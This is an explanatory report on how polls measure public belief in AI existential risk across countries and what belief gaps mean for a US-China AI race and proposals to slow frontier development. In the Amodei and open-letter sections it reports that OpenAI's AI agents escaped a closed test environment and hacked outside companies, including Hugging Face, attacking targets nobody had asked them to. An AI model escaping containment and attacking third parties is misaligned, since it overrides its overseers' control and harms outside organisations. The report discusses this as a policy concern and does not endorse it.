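# Public belief in AI existential risk across countries, and what it means for an international AI race

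## What the claim says and how belief about AI risk is measured

Some researchers, officials and company heads think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, and pollsters in a growing number of countries now ask the public whether it agrees. People cite the answers in an argument about international competition. According to this argument, if people in a rival country do not fear advanced AI, their government feels no pressure to slow its development. A country that slowed down alone would fall behind, its voters would see this, and it would eventually abandon the slowdown.

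An existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The second category includes outcomes in which people survive but have no say over what happens to them. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh groups the possible causes of extinction into exogenous threats, such as an asteroid impact, and anthropogenic ones, such as war or a catastrophic physics accident. AI would be an anthropogenic threat, which is why slowing down is an option. People worry about losing control of AI because developers train systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system could acquire goals that nobody intended. If it were more capable than people, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

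An AI race is a contest in which each side expects to gain by reaching advanced AI first and may cut back on safety to do so. In a unilateral slowdown, one state or developer slows its work on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) without a matching commitment from rivals. In a coordinated slowdown, two or more rivals slow down together and can check each other's compliance. The claim is about unilateral slowdowns, so someone who fully accepts it can still want a coordinated one. A person or government that favours slowing down only if rivals do too is a conditional supporter.

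### The four links

The argument is a chain, and each link is open to its own evidence:

1. **Belief differs.** A smaller share of people in the rival country than at home think that AI could end humanity. The difference between the two shares is the belief gap.
2. **Public belief moves governments.** Leaders slow AI development, or decline to, partly because of what their populations fear.
3. **Unequal belief changes how the race goes.** The side that sees less danger presses on, and the side that slowed loses something it cares about, such as a commercial or military lead.
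4. **Voters at home withdraw support when rivals carry on.** People who backed the slowdown conclude that it costs them their position and buys no safety.

Foreign opinion does the damage the claim describes only if all four conditions hold. If the rival government ignores its public, even a wide belief gap may make no difference, because its officials will decide whether to race based on their own views. If voters at home want to slow down regardless of what other countries do, the slowdown policy survives even though the country loses ground.

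Even if a link in this chain is broken, a unilateral slowdown may still fail. A government could press on for profit or military advantage even though its population is terrified, and the country that slowed alone would be no better off. The claim would then be right about the outcome but wrong about the cause, which matters to anyone deciding whether to try to change minds abroad. The chain is also weaker when applied to a single company, because its closest competitor may be in the same country and answer to the same public. A belief gap between nations would then explain little about the pressure on the company.

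### Six ways of asking

Polls are the most direct evidence of whether belief in AI existential risk differs across countries. However, much of the polling on AI measures general concern, which is worry about AI as a whole, including jobs, fakes and privacy. A person can have that worry without believing in existential risk. Extinction questions, which ask directly whether AI could destroy or end humanity, are scarce. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, an online collection of 1,785 poll questions, has 161 questions from 37 countries in its group on general feelings about AI. Its three groups on extinction have 21 questions in total, and none of these groups covers more than ten countries.

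Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, their review of the field for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They drew partly on a database of English-language survey questions from 2014 to 2023. About three-quarters of those questions concerned only people in the Global North, the world's richer countries, and fewer than a tenth concerned only people in the Global South. Among the 189 public opinion studies in the database, 88% of questions dealt with what people know or believe, 4% with what they feel and 7% with what they do. The small share on behaviour is a problem for the claim, because two of its links concern how governments act on public fear and how voters act when a rival carries on.

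Six types of question recur in the evidence. The wordings below are samples, shortened from the ones that pollsters use.

| Type | Sample wording | What the headline figure usually counts |
|---|---|---|
| Graded risk | "How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity: almost certain, significant, moderate, very low or none?" | Everyone from "moderate" upwards |
| Concern | "How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival?" | "Very" plus "somewhat" concerned |
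| Likelihood | "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" | "Likely" answers, or a middle estimate in per cent |
| Ranking | "Which of these threats could most plausibly end humanity? Choose up to three." | Everyone who includes AI |
| Unprompted mention | "What might cause human extinction this century?" (no list offered) | Everyone who names AI |
| Salience | "Which two political issues matter most to you?" | Everyone who names AI |

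**Graded risk.** The labels in the table come from a poll that Public First, a London research firm, conducted for Politico in six countries in September 2026. A graded scale lets people say how large they think the risk is, and using the same scale in several countries in the same week lets a pollster compare the full range of answers. But the labels have no numbers attached, so one person may use "moderate" to mean a one in a hundred chance and another to mean one in three. The share of people said to believe in the risk then depends on which answers a reader counts as belief. *Poll* (2026), from the American news site The Blaze, counted everyone who answered "moderate" or higher as believing that AI could wipe out humanity. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account of the same poll, used the phrase "at least a moderate risk",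 which is closer to the answers people chose.

Questions about **concern** measure a feeling that mixes how likely an event seems with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty may be more concerned than someone who expects it but has stopped worrying. Dreksler and colleagues point out that pollsters rarely ask, and respondents rarely make clear, whether concern reflects the event's likelihood as well as its severity. The question in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is also easy to answer with concern, since it is about AI that could "potentially" threaten human survival. It doesn't separate an AI system acting on its own from people using AI against each other. Quinnipiac covered that distinction in another question, and a question like that is worth looking for whenever a concern figure is used to measure fear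 of losing control of AI.

**Likelihood** questions come closest to measuring belief in the ordinary sense. Pollsters collect the answers either in words ("somewhat likely") or as percentages, which look more exact than they are. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes its earlier study, which asked people how likely extinction from AI was by 2100. The most common answer was very low, but the median (the middle answer when all are ranked) was many times higher, and a writer could report either as the typical view. The time limit also matters, because a person who thinks the danger is remote this decade may think it serious over a century. If a question gives no date, each respondent has to assume one.

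The same people can rank risks differently by likelihood than by concern. YouGov, a polling company, asked Americans how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction and how likely they thought each was. An act of God ranked below AI on concern but among the top three on likelihood. The gap in belief between two countries therefore can't be measured by comparing answers about concern in one with answers about likelihood in the other.

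**Ranking against other threats.** YouGov (2022) let respondents pick up to three threats from a list that included nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, solar flares, the dying out of bees, and robots and AI. Such a list gives people something to weigh AI against, which the questions above do not. Dreksler and colleagues warn that readers may draw overly strong conclusions from questions about AI alone. But a ranking doesn't show how large respondents think the risk is. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity will leave it out if three other dangers seem likelier, and it may be picked by someone who thinks extinction from any cause is nearly impossible. The share picking AI can also fall because a war breaks out, even if nobody's opinion of AI has changed. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* includes a question of this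 type from nine countries, so the same caution applies to comparisons between them.

**Unprompted mention.** The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked people to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, without suggesting any. Rethink Priorities thinks this approach may be better at catching the threats that occur to people spontaneously. Because respondents have to think of AI themselves, the share who name it is useful for tracking whether the public has absorbed a warning. It is a poor measure of how many people reject the idea, since people who don't name AI may still agree that it is a risk if asked. Researchers also have to decide whether answers such as "technology" or "robots" count as AI.

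**Salience.** Salience is how high a person ranks an issue among those that decide their vote or attention. A person can believe in a risk without ranking it high. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), published in the American magazine The Argument, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that measured both belief and salience. Nearly all the voters who said AI was likely to cause extinction left it out of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter who ranks AI third counts the same as one who never thinks about it. Still, a politician looking for votes will learn more from how voters rank AI than from whether they fear it, so salience is the measure that bears most on whether public belief moves governments. However, a voter who puts AI first may be thinking of jobs rather than extinction.

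None of these six types mentions rivals, so none can test whether voters withdraw support when other countries carry on. Testing that requires a policy question that includes the competition. According to Digi24, Public First asked poll respondents whether they could accept their country falling behind others in AI if that meant a safer and more responsible approach. This still doesn't match the situation in the claim, because respondents were imagining a loss they had not yet experienced.

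### Samples and margins of error

A poll represents a population only if the people who answer resemble those who do not. The textbook method is to give everyone in the population an equal chance of selection, but this is too difficult and expensive for most pollsters. Some come close with a probability-based panel, whose members are recruited at random, for instance from a list of addresses, and then questioned online. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses such a panel and repeats its core questions from one wave to the next. Cheaper online panels are made up of people who signed up themselves. Pollsters then set quotas for age, sex or region, or give extra weight to groups that are too small in the sample, and hope that the volunteers think like the rest of the population.

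Among the 112 academic studies in the database for which Dreksler and colleagues report the method, 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments, 39% used some form of quota or adjustment, and 18% used probability samples.

The margin of error is the allowance for chance in who happened to be selected. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the usual formula is

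margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 1,000 people and an even split (*p* = 0.5), the margin of error is 0.031, or about three percentage points either way. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if pollsters drew many such samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share.

Weighting widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some answers count for more than others provides less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 people, for which the formula gives a margin of 2.7 points. The survey's design effect, the factor by which weighting and the sampling method inflate the variance, was 1.68, so the sample was as informative as about 790 people drawn at random, and the true margin was 3.5 points. Not every pollster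 makes this correction. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Public First poll, gives a margin of 2.2 points for samples of just over 2,000 in each country, which is the formula's result with no allowance for weighting.

The difference in belief between two countries is subject to the sampling error of both polls. If each national figure has a margin of error of 2.2 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 3.1 points, so a two-point gap may be due to sampling error alone. Subgroups, such as one party's voters, have even wider margins.

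A survey's margin of error doesn't account for errors that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The wording of a question changes the result, and translation adds to the problem. Some people also answer carelessly or as a joke. Dreksler and colleagues cite work by the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, which found that 4–7% of respondents in opt-in online polls gave bogus answers that tended to be positive. Such answers are a minor problem for an item that half the sample endorses, but they could make up a large part of the figure for one that few endorse, such as the view that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

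Others have no opinion and give one anyway. Only 11% of the questions in the database came with a "don't know" option. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that her team often offers "Not sure" and that about a fifth of people choose it on some questions. Without that option, those people have to pick a side or skip the question, so on a subject as unfamiliar as human extinction, an answer of "somewhat likely" may be little more than a guess.

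## Four views of what low concern abroad means for a slowdown

People who disagree about whether to slow AI often start from the same observation, that the Chinese public seems less worried about the technology than the American public. Some think a rival's indifference makes a unilateral slowdown pointless, while others want to reduce the worry at home. A third group focuses on governments and laboratories, which could reach a deal whatever their populations think. A fourth thinks racing is a mistake even if the rival never stops. The debate is mostly about the United States and China because they lead in AI by most measures.

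### Indifference abroad defeats restraint

A common view is that slowing down alone lets whoever worries least take the lead. It has no clear author and appears mainly in replies to proposals for slowing down. One of its plainest statements comes from an opponent of the view, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In a Time article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) described the worry that a pause by a careful laboratory would leave humanity's future "in the hands of a more reckless lab", possibly a Chinese one.

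The careful version of the argument is about which developers stay in the lead. Developers and governments differ in how much danger they see. If those who see the most danger slow down, they lose the lead, and decisions about the most capable systems pass to people who take fewer precautions. The world gets those systems a little later, and they may be less safe. The country that slowed also loses whatever the lead gave it in trade, military strength and influence. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, stressed influence in a May 2026 policy paper, arguing that democracies must lead because the leaders can "shape the rules and norms that govern these systems".

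Some people reach the same conclusion without giving much weight to extinction. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". If that risk outranks all the others, no danger from the technology could justify giving up the lead. People who distrust talk of a race can also accept part of this argument. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises the case for American dominance at length but grants that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues.

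How much a slowdown would hurt the United States depends on the size of its lead over China, and estimates of that lead vary widely. In June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", as quoted in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months, down from 12 to 14. If every American developer stopped for six weeks while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the United States would lose about a quarter of a six-month lead, but half or more of a lead of two to three months.

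That calculation holds only if the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. American security agencies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, which means training a system on the answers of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and described distillation as common practice in the industry. To the extent that Chinese developers do distill American models, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too, and the lead would shrink less than calculated.

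The premise that China is indifferent is also questionable. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, the American political commentator Richard Hanania noted how readily the Chinese state uses force to suppress potential harms. He gave the example of a video game trailer whose Chinese version blurred out smoking and cleavage, and asked why such a government was not already trying to slow AI research. Its officials may see little danger. Or they may see the danger but, because China is behind, expect to gain nothing by slowing down before the leader does. They would then be conditional supporters of a slowdown, though they would look indifferent from abroad.

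Chinese readers do encounter the warnings. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that when Amodei published an essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese platform WeChat, gave its followers a faithful and earnest summary within a day. Those followers may include people who build AI systems, though readers of a technology account don't represent the Chinese public.

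Other critics doubt that the lead is worth so much. Much of the case for keeping it assumes a decisive strategic advantage, in which the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI can dominate everyone else. The Asia Society analysts reply that AI development has no finish line and that competitors can copy the leader, noting that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly argues, according to the center, that an arms race implies that whoever reaches the finish line first wins, which is not how AI works. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to cover, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If these critics are right, a country that slowed down could catch up later. But even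 a short-lived lead could matter a great deal if a war or a major cyberattack happened during it.

### Worry at home is the handicap

Sacks has made the fullest public case that a country's own pessimism about AI could make it lose the race. He is a venture capitalist who became President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. That June he told an industry conference that Trump's directive to him was that "the United States has to win the AI race", as MeriTalk reported. By November, according to Fortune (2025), he was also citing opinion polls in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This 44-percentage-point difference is the optimism gap. Sacks blamed it on "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He accused the foundation of paying for a global publicity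 campaign about "Godlike" AI.

Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he warned that a "fit of pessimism" and "1,200 different AI laws in the states" could lose the country the race (Fortune, 2026). In June 2026 he gave the same warning about an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve AI systems before release, as the American Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. He said the country's lead was so short that "every month counts".

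The argument is plausible because frightened voters elect legislators who regulate AI, and may themselves oppose the data centres developers use to train and run it. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a moratorium on building data centres a month before Sacks spoke in Davos. Anthropic, which is far from Sacks on AI regulation, calls computing power the most important ingredient in frontier AI and says democracies have much more of it than China. A moratorium would therefore weaken the United States where its advantage is greatest, while a Chinese developer whose neighbours welcome AI would not face that obstacle.

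Trump used similar language in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace of development. On 13 September he blamed very negative forces for exaggerating the dangers, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). He wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). On 14 September he called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In these remarks Trump reached the same conclusion as Sacks, but he blamed the people who spread the worry and did not cite polling or compare populations.

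Someone who thinks a slowdown can't work if people abroad are unconcerned may wish that people in China were more afraid. Sacks would rather Americans were less afraid. That makes sense only if Americans are more worried than the danger warrants, and the polls he cites can't show whether they are. A large gap in optimism is equally consistent with Americans overestimating the risk and with people in China underestimating it.

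The figures also cover AI as a whole, not existential risk in particular. Sacks's explanation of the gap has less support than the gap itself. A difference between two countries doesn't establish its cause, and he told the Davos audience that optimism was lower in Western countries generally. Unless a campaign to reshape the American debate also caused the pessimism in the other Western countries, something else must have contributed to it.

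Companies have an interest in this argument too. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes how the technology industry has invoked the race with China to win military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told its writer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The writer accepts that some people who make the argument believe it. The argument can still be sound if companies profit from it, but their interest is a reason to check its figures more closely.

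### Governments and laboratories decide, and they can bargain

Others think foreign public opinion matters little because the public does not run AI programmes. In their view, a slowdown depends on whether a few governments and companies see a shared danger. Nuclear rivals have made agreements without first persuading their populations to adopt the same view, and this group thinks AI rivals could do the same.

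Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, makes the case from shared interest. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, argues that an AI system that threatened humanity's survival would be undesirable on anyone's account of what AI should do, so both powers have reason to prevent one. He makes three proposals:

- A joint committee of officials and outside experts would keep an up-to-date list of tests for dangerous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to humans in AI systems. Scientists from both countries could use it to share warning signs, especially in systems whose workings companies keep secret.
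- The two governments would jointly track and neutralise dangerous AI agents that criminals, fanatics or other third parties release.
- Universities in both countries would work together on existential risk, partly to narrow the distance between what experts and the public understand about it.

None of these steps is a slowdown, although the shared tests could later help to police one. The first two need no change in public opinion in either country. Wong gives the public a role in his third proposal, but as something cooperation would improve, not as a condition for starting.

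He also describes one such conversation, a panel that Sanders held on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026 with the US-based researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance joined by video. They discussed the danger of runaway AI and the scope for cooperation. Two weeks later, after a summit in Beijing, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". The academics on the panel could not commit their governments to anything, and Wong doesn't claim that the panel caused the talks.

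On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked Washington to back international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces their successors. This could speed up progress, though the signatories thought it hard to predict by how much. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

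Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures on the letter the day after it was published and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later and named Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, among the signatories. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

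Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. In that situation, asking for tools to coordinate makes more sense than stopping alone. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the race would accept a coordinated slowdown. But the companies named in these reports are all American or American-owned, so the letter shows willingness only on the American side.

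#### Amodei's plan

Amodei published the most detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for changing course: AI had begun to speed up development of its own successors, and the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

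In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because models were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous ones would behave. The question then was "what would you do with the extra time?" By 2026 he thought researchers had plenty to study, and that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He added that pacing would mean companies taking enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders checking that they had, without halting training or technical progress.

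His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law might be an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while recognizing how hard it is to verify compliance.

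The claim about indifference abroad bears on the last step of Amodei's proposal, which is pacing worldwide. He wrote that this "will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as KPBS reported. He therefore wanted to keep the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He told CBS News that the "hardest dilemma" of his proposal was that China and other adversaries might not slow down, according to Exame.

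Amodei was firmer about a complete stop in a sequel published on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He therefore accepts the argument that restraint fails if a rival carries on when it is made against a complete stop, but rejects it when it is made against a partial slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sums up Amodei's answer to the objection about China: the United States has other ways to hold China back, it must weigh that rivalry against the need for safety, and its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

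But if America's lead over China is six to twelve months, its developers can't slow down by a year or two on their own and still be ahead at the end. To stay ahead, they would need export controls to lengthen the lead or China to slow down too. Kumari notes that Amodei himself acknowledges that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down alone.

Those two remedies may also conflict. China's foreign ministry responded to the September essay by condemning "fearmongering". In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser made a related objection, arguing that China was unlikely to negotiate with people who called it a grave danger. The adviser also cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat.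 Public opinion could then matter after all, since voters who learn to fear China may refuse the deal that their leaders need. The adviser conceded that the study covered the public and not political leaders.

Anthropic also tried a small unilateral slowdown. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and put new frontier releases on hold. It also requires itself to wait 14 days before using its most advanced new models to help develop their successors, except for safety work, and Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Meanwhile, Google, another American company, had released four frontier models since mid-October.

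*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a separate objection, about whether companies should set the pace at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed new rules for the race. His objection doesn't rule out a bargain between governments, but it does mean that a bargain negotiated mainly by the leading laboratories might protect their position more than public safety.

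### Restraint pays whatever others believe

A country with good reason to think that advanced AI would destroy it gains nothing by building it first. On this basis, Grace has argued for several years that restraint is in a country's interest whatever others believe. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with someone who fears that another developer will build a machine that seizes control of the world and annihilates humanity. One response is to build a different machine that seizes control sooner but without the destruction. Grace proposed at least considering the alternative, to "try to avert such machines being built at all" while it remains unclear how dangerous they are.

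Much of the essay is about why people dismissed that option so quickly. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Matuschak's reading notes, highlights the essay's claim that people in the field took on the extraordinary task of building a superhuman intelligence, yet treated slowing down as impossible or not worth trying. If that claim is right, "the rival will never stop" may be an assumption that few people have tested.

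Her article for Time applied the point to arms races. In an ordinary arms race, one side can win and leave the other at its mercy. In an AI race, the winner may be the AI itself. The more likely that outcome is, the less a side gains by speeding up, even if it cares only about its own interests.

Grace (2026) returned to the subject in April with *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a reply to people who point out that companies and countries plainly are racing. She accepts that they are going fast and that they call it a race, but argues that people can behave as if there were a prize when there isn't one. She compares them to chess champions in one room, whose aggressive play doesn't prove that there is a tournament. She concludes only that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

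Bauschard finds a similar problem in Amodei's September essay. Amodei warns that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control, but he also wants the United States to hold an overwhelming lead in it. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, soldiers and alliances.

Some politicians have drawn a stronger conclusion than Grace's. On the evening Amodei's second essay was published, Representative Greg Casar wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and promoted a bill he had written with Sanders (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). His post didn't make the ban conditional on what other countries do. Sanders, however, had invited the Chinese scientists to Capitol Hill to talk about cooperation, so he isn't relying on American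 restraint alone.

This view faces a difficulty because a country that stops is still in danger from its rival's systems. If the rival would build an equally dangerous system a few months later, stopping gains little beyond those months, though they are still valuable if researchers use them well or diplomats use them to reach an agreement. Racing makes sense if the leader's extra care would make its system much safer than the rival's, so Grace's argument is strongest when the danger is high no matter how careful the developer is.

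People who share her fears can also disagree about timing. One technical objection is that chips keep improving during a pause, so developers could make a sudden jump when work resumes and have less time to notice problems. Whether that happens depends on how the slowdown ends and whether it covers computing power as well as research.

### Where the four views part

The disagreements are over four questions, one for each step in the claim. The table gives the answer each view depends on.

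| Question | Indifference abroad defeats restraint | Worry at home is the handicap | Governments and laboratories can bargain | Restraint pays whatever others believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far does belief in the danger differ between countries? | Widely, with the rival's people less afraid | Widely, with people at home too afraid | Any answer will do, if leaders on both sides see the danger | Any answer will do |
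| Does public belief move governments? | Yes, in the rival country | Yes, at home | Less than the judgement of officials and developers | Enough at home to start a slowdown, unless leaders start one themselves |
| What does unequal belief do to the race? | It gives the less worried side a lead worth having | It gives the more optimistic side a lead worth more than the caution | It makes a deal harder but not impossible | It may put the less worried side in front, but with no prize to win |
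| Does support for slowing down at home depend on rivals? | Yes, and voters give up when the rival carries on | No, or the handicap would disappear once the country fell behind | It may, since a deal would satisfy conditional supporters | No, or the slowdown ends before it has done any good |

The two views most hostile to a slowdown depend on conflicting assumptions about how American voters would react if China caught up. If voters would turn against restraint, their worry about AI is a smaller handicap than Sacks fears. If they would keep supporting it, he has more reason to be concerned, but the other view, that voters will abandon a unilateral slowdown, is wrong.

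Both views that favour restraint can hold despite a wide belief gap between countries. A bargain needs leaders who see the danger, even if their people don't, and some way to check compliance. Grace's argument needs neither, but it requires a much greater danger, one high enough to make winning worthless even for a careful developer.

The length of the slowdown also matters. Someone could support a six-week delay whatever China does, support a two-year delay only as part of an agreement, and oppose a permanent stop. Amodei's position is close to this. A poll question about whether to "slow down AI" that gives no length would group that person with someone who wants an immediate ban.

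## How many people think AI could end humanity, country by country

The best recent comparison of belief in AI existential risk is Public First's poll for Politico, which surveyed 12,407 adults in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain on 13–15 September 2026. In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity.

### Six Western countries

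Germany and Spain account for most of the variation. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, a French report on the poll, notes that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely than the French to see a risk of this size. The share was close to two-thirds in the other four countries, according to Digi24.

| Country | Adults who see at least a "moderate" risk that AI will destroy humanity |
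|---|---|
| United Kingdom and Canada | Nearly two-thirds; one of the two has the highest figure, 65% |
| United States | 63% |
| France | 62.3% |
| Germany and Spain | More than half; one of the two has the lowest figure, 55% |

The highest and lowest figures differ by ten points, well beyond the three-point margin of error for a difference between two countries. The United States and France differ by less than a point, which is too small a gap to measure. Translation could explain part of the lower German and Spanish figures if "moderate" sounds stronger or weaker in those languages. However, the French also answered a translated question, and their figure was about the same as the American one.

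The American and French results differ more when broken down by answer. The American figures below come from The Blaze and the French ones from Clubic.

| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 12.2% |
| Significant | 20% | 23.5% |
| Moderate | 26% | 26.6% |

The share of people who answer "almost certain" is about five points higher in the United States than in France, a larger gap than sampling error would explain. Adding the "significant" answers reduces the gap to 1.3 points, and adding the "moderate" ones reduces it to 0.7. The American "almost certain" share is also high compared with the other four countries. IRTAFAX gives a six-country average of 12%, which implies about 11% in those four. So the United States has an unusually large minority who expect the worst, but a typical share of people who take the danger seriously.

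Few people dismiss the danger outright. In each country, between 22% and 33% said the risk was very low or nonexistent, and in France only 6.3% said there was none. Some respondents had no opinion, including at least 4% of the US sample, since 63% saw a moderate risk or worse and at most 33% saw a very low risk or none.

The timing probably affected the answers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September over what he considered out-of-control development. Amodei's first essay on pacing came out on 12 September, the day before interviewing began, and on 14 September Trump dismissed the extinction warnings as a hoax. The subject was getting some of its heaviest news coverage ever that week, so alarm may have been at a temporary peak. In the United States, Trump's remark may have made some of his supporters less worried.

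Public First also asked whether AI lab employees who warn that AI will kill everyone really believe it or are marketing their products. In all six countries, more people thought the warnings were sincere than thought they were marketing. In France, 49.2% thought they were sincere and 25.4% thought they were marketing, though the latter figure was 34.2% among people aged 25 to 34. Trump's 2024 voters were more likely to suspect marketing than Kamala Harris's.

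Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American policy group, told Politico that the poll fitted the usual pattern of a technology panic, with few harms so far and much fear about the future. He pointed out that in every country except Spain at least a third of adults rarely or never used AI, and he expected fear to fade as they gained experience. Spain fits his explanation, because more people there use AI and fewer see a serious risk. But fewer people also saw a serious risk in Germany, where at least a third of adults rarely or never used AI, so his explanation doesn't fit there. It doesn't fit young French adults well either. Only 4.8% of those aged 18 to 24 never use AI, yet they were the age group most in favour of pausing its development.

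### How much the wording matters

Poll results vary much more within the United States than the ten points that separate countries. A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026 found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Jain reports that in late May and early June, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. A Yahoo and YouGov poll from autumn 2025, described by Android Central, falls between the two.

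| What the American figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Published 30 September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a "moderate" risk that AI will destroy humanity (Public First) | 13–15 September 2026 | 63% |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity (Yahoo and YouGov) | Autumn 2025 | 53% |
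| "Significant" risk or "almost certain" (Public First) | 13–15 September 2026 | 37% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI (The Argument) | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 27% |
| "Almost certain" (Public First) | 13–15 September 2026 | 17% |

Three of the six rows come from the same people answering the same question on the same days, so changes in opinion can't explain why they range from 17% to 63%.

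The Quinnipiac and Public First figures are from the same month, but they differ by as much as the figures for the most and least worried of the six countries. If both polls are accurate, about a tenth of Americans are concerned that AI threatens human survival but would rate the threat as less than moderate or can't rate it.

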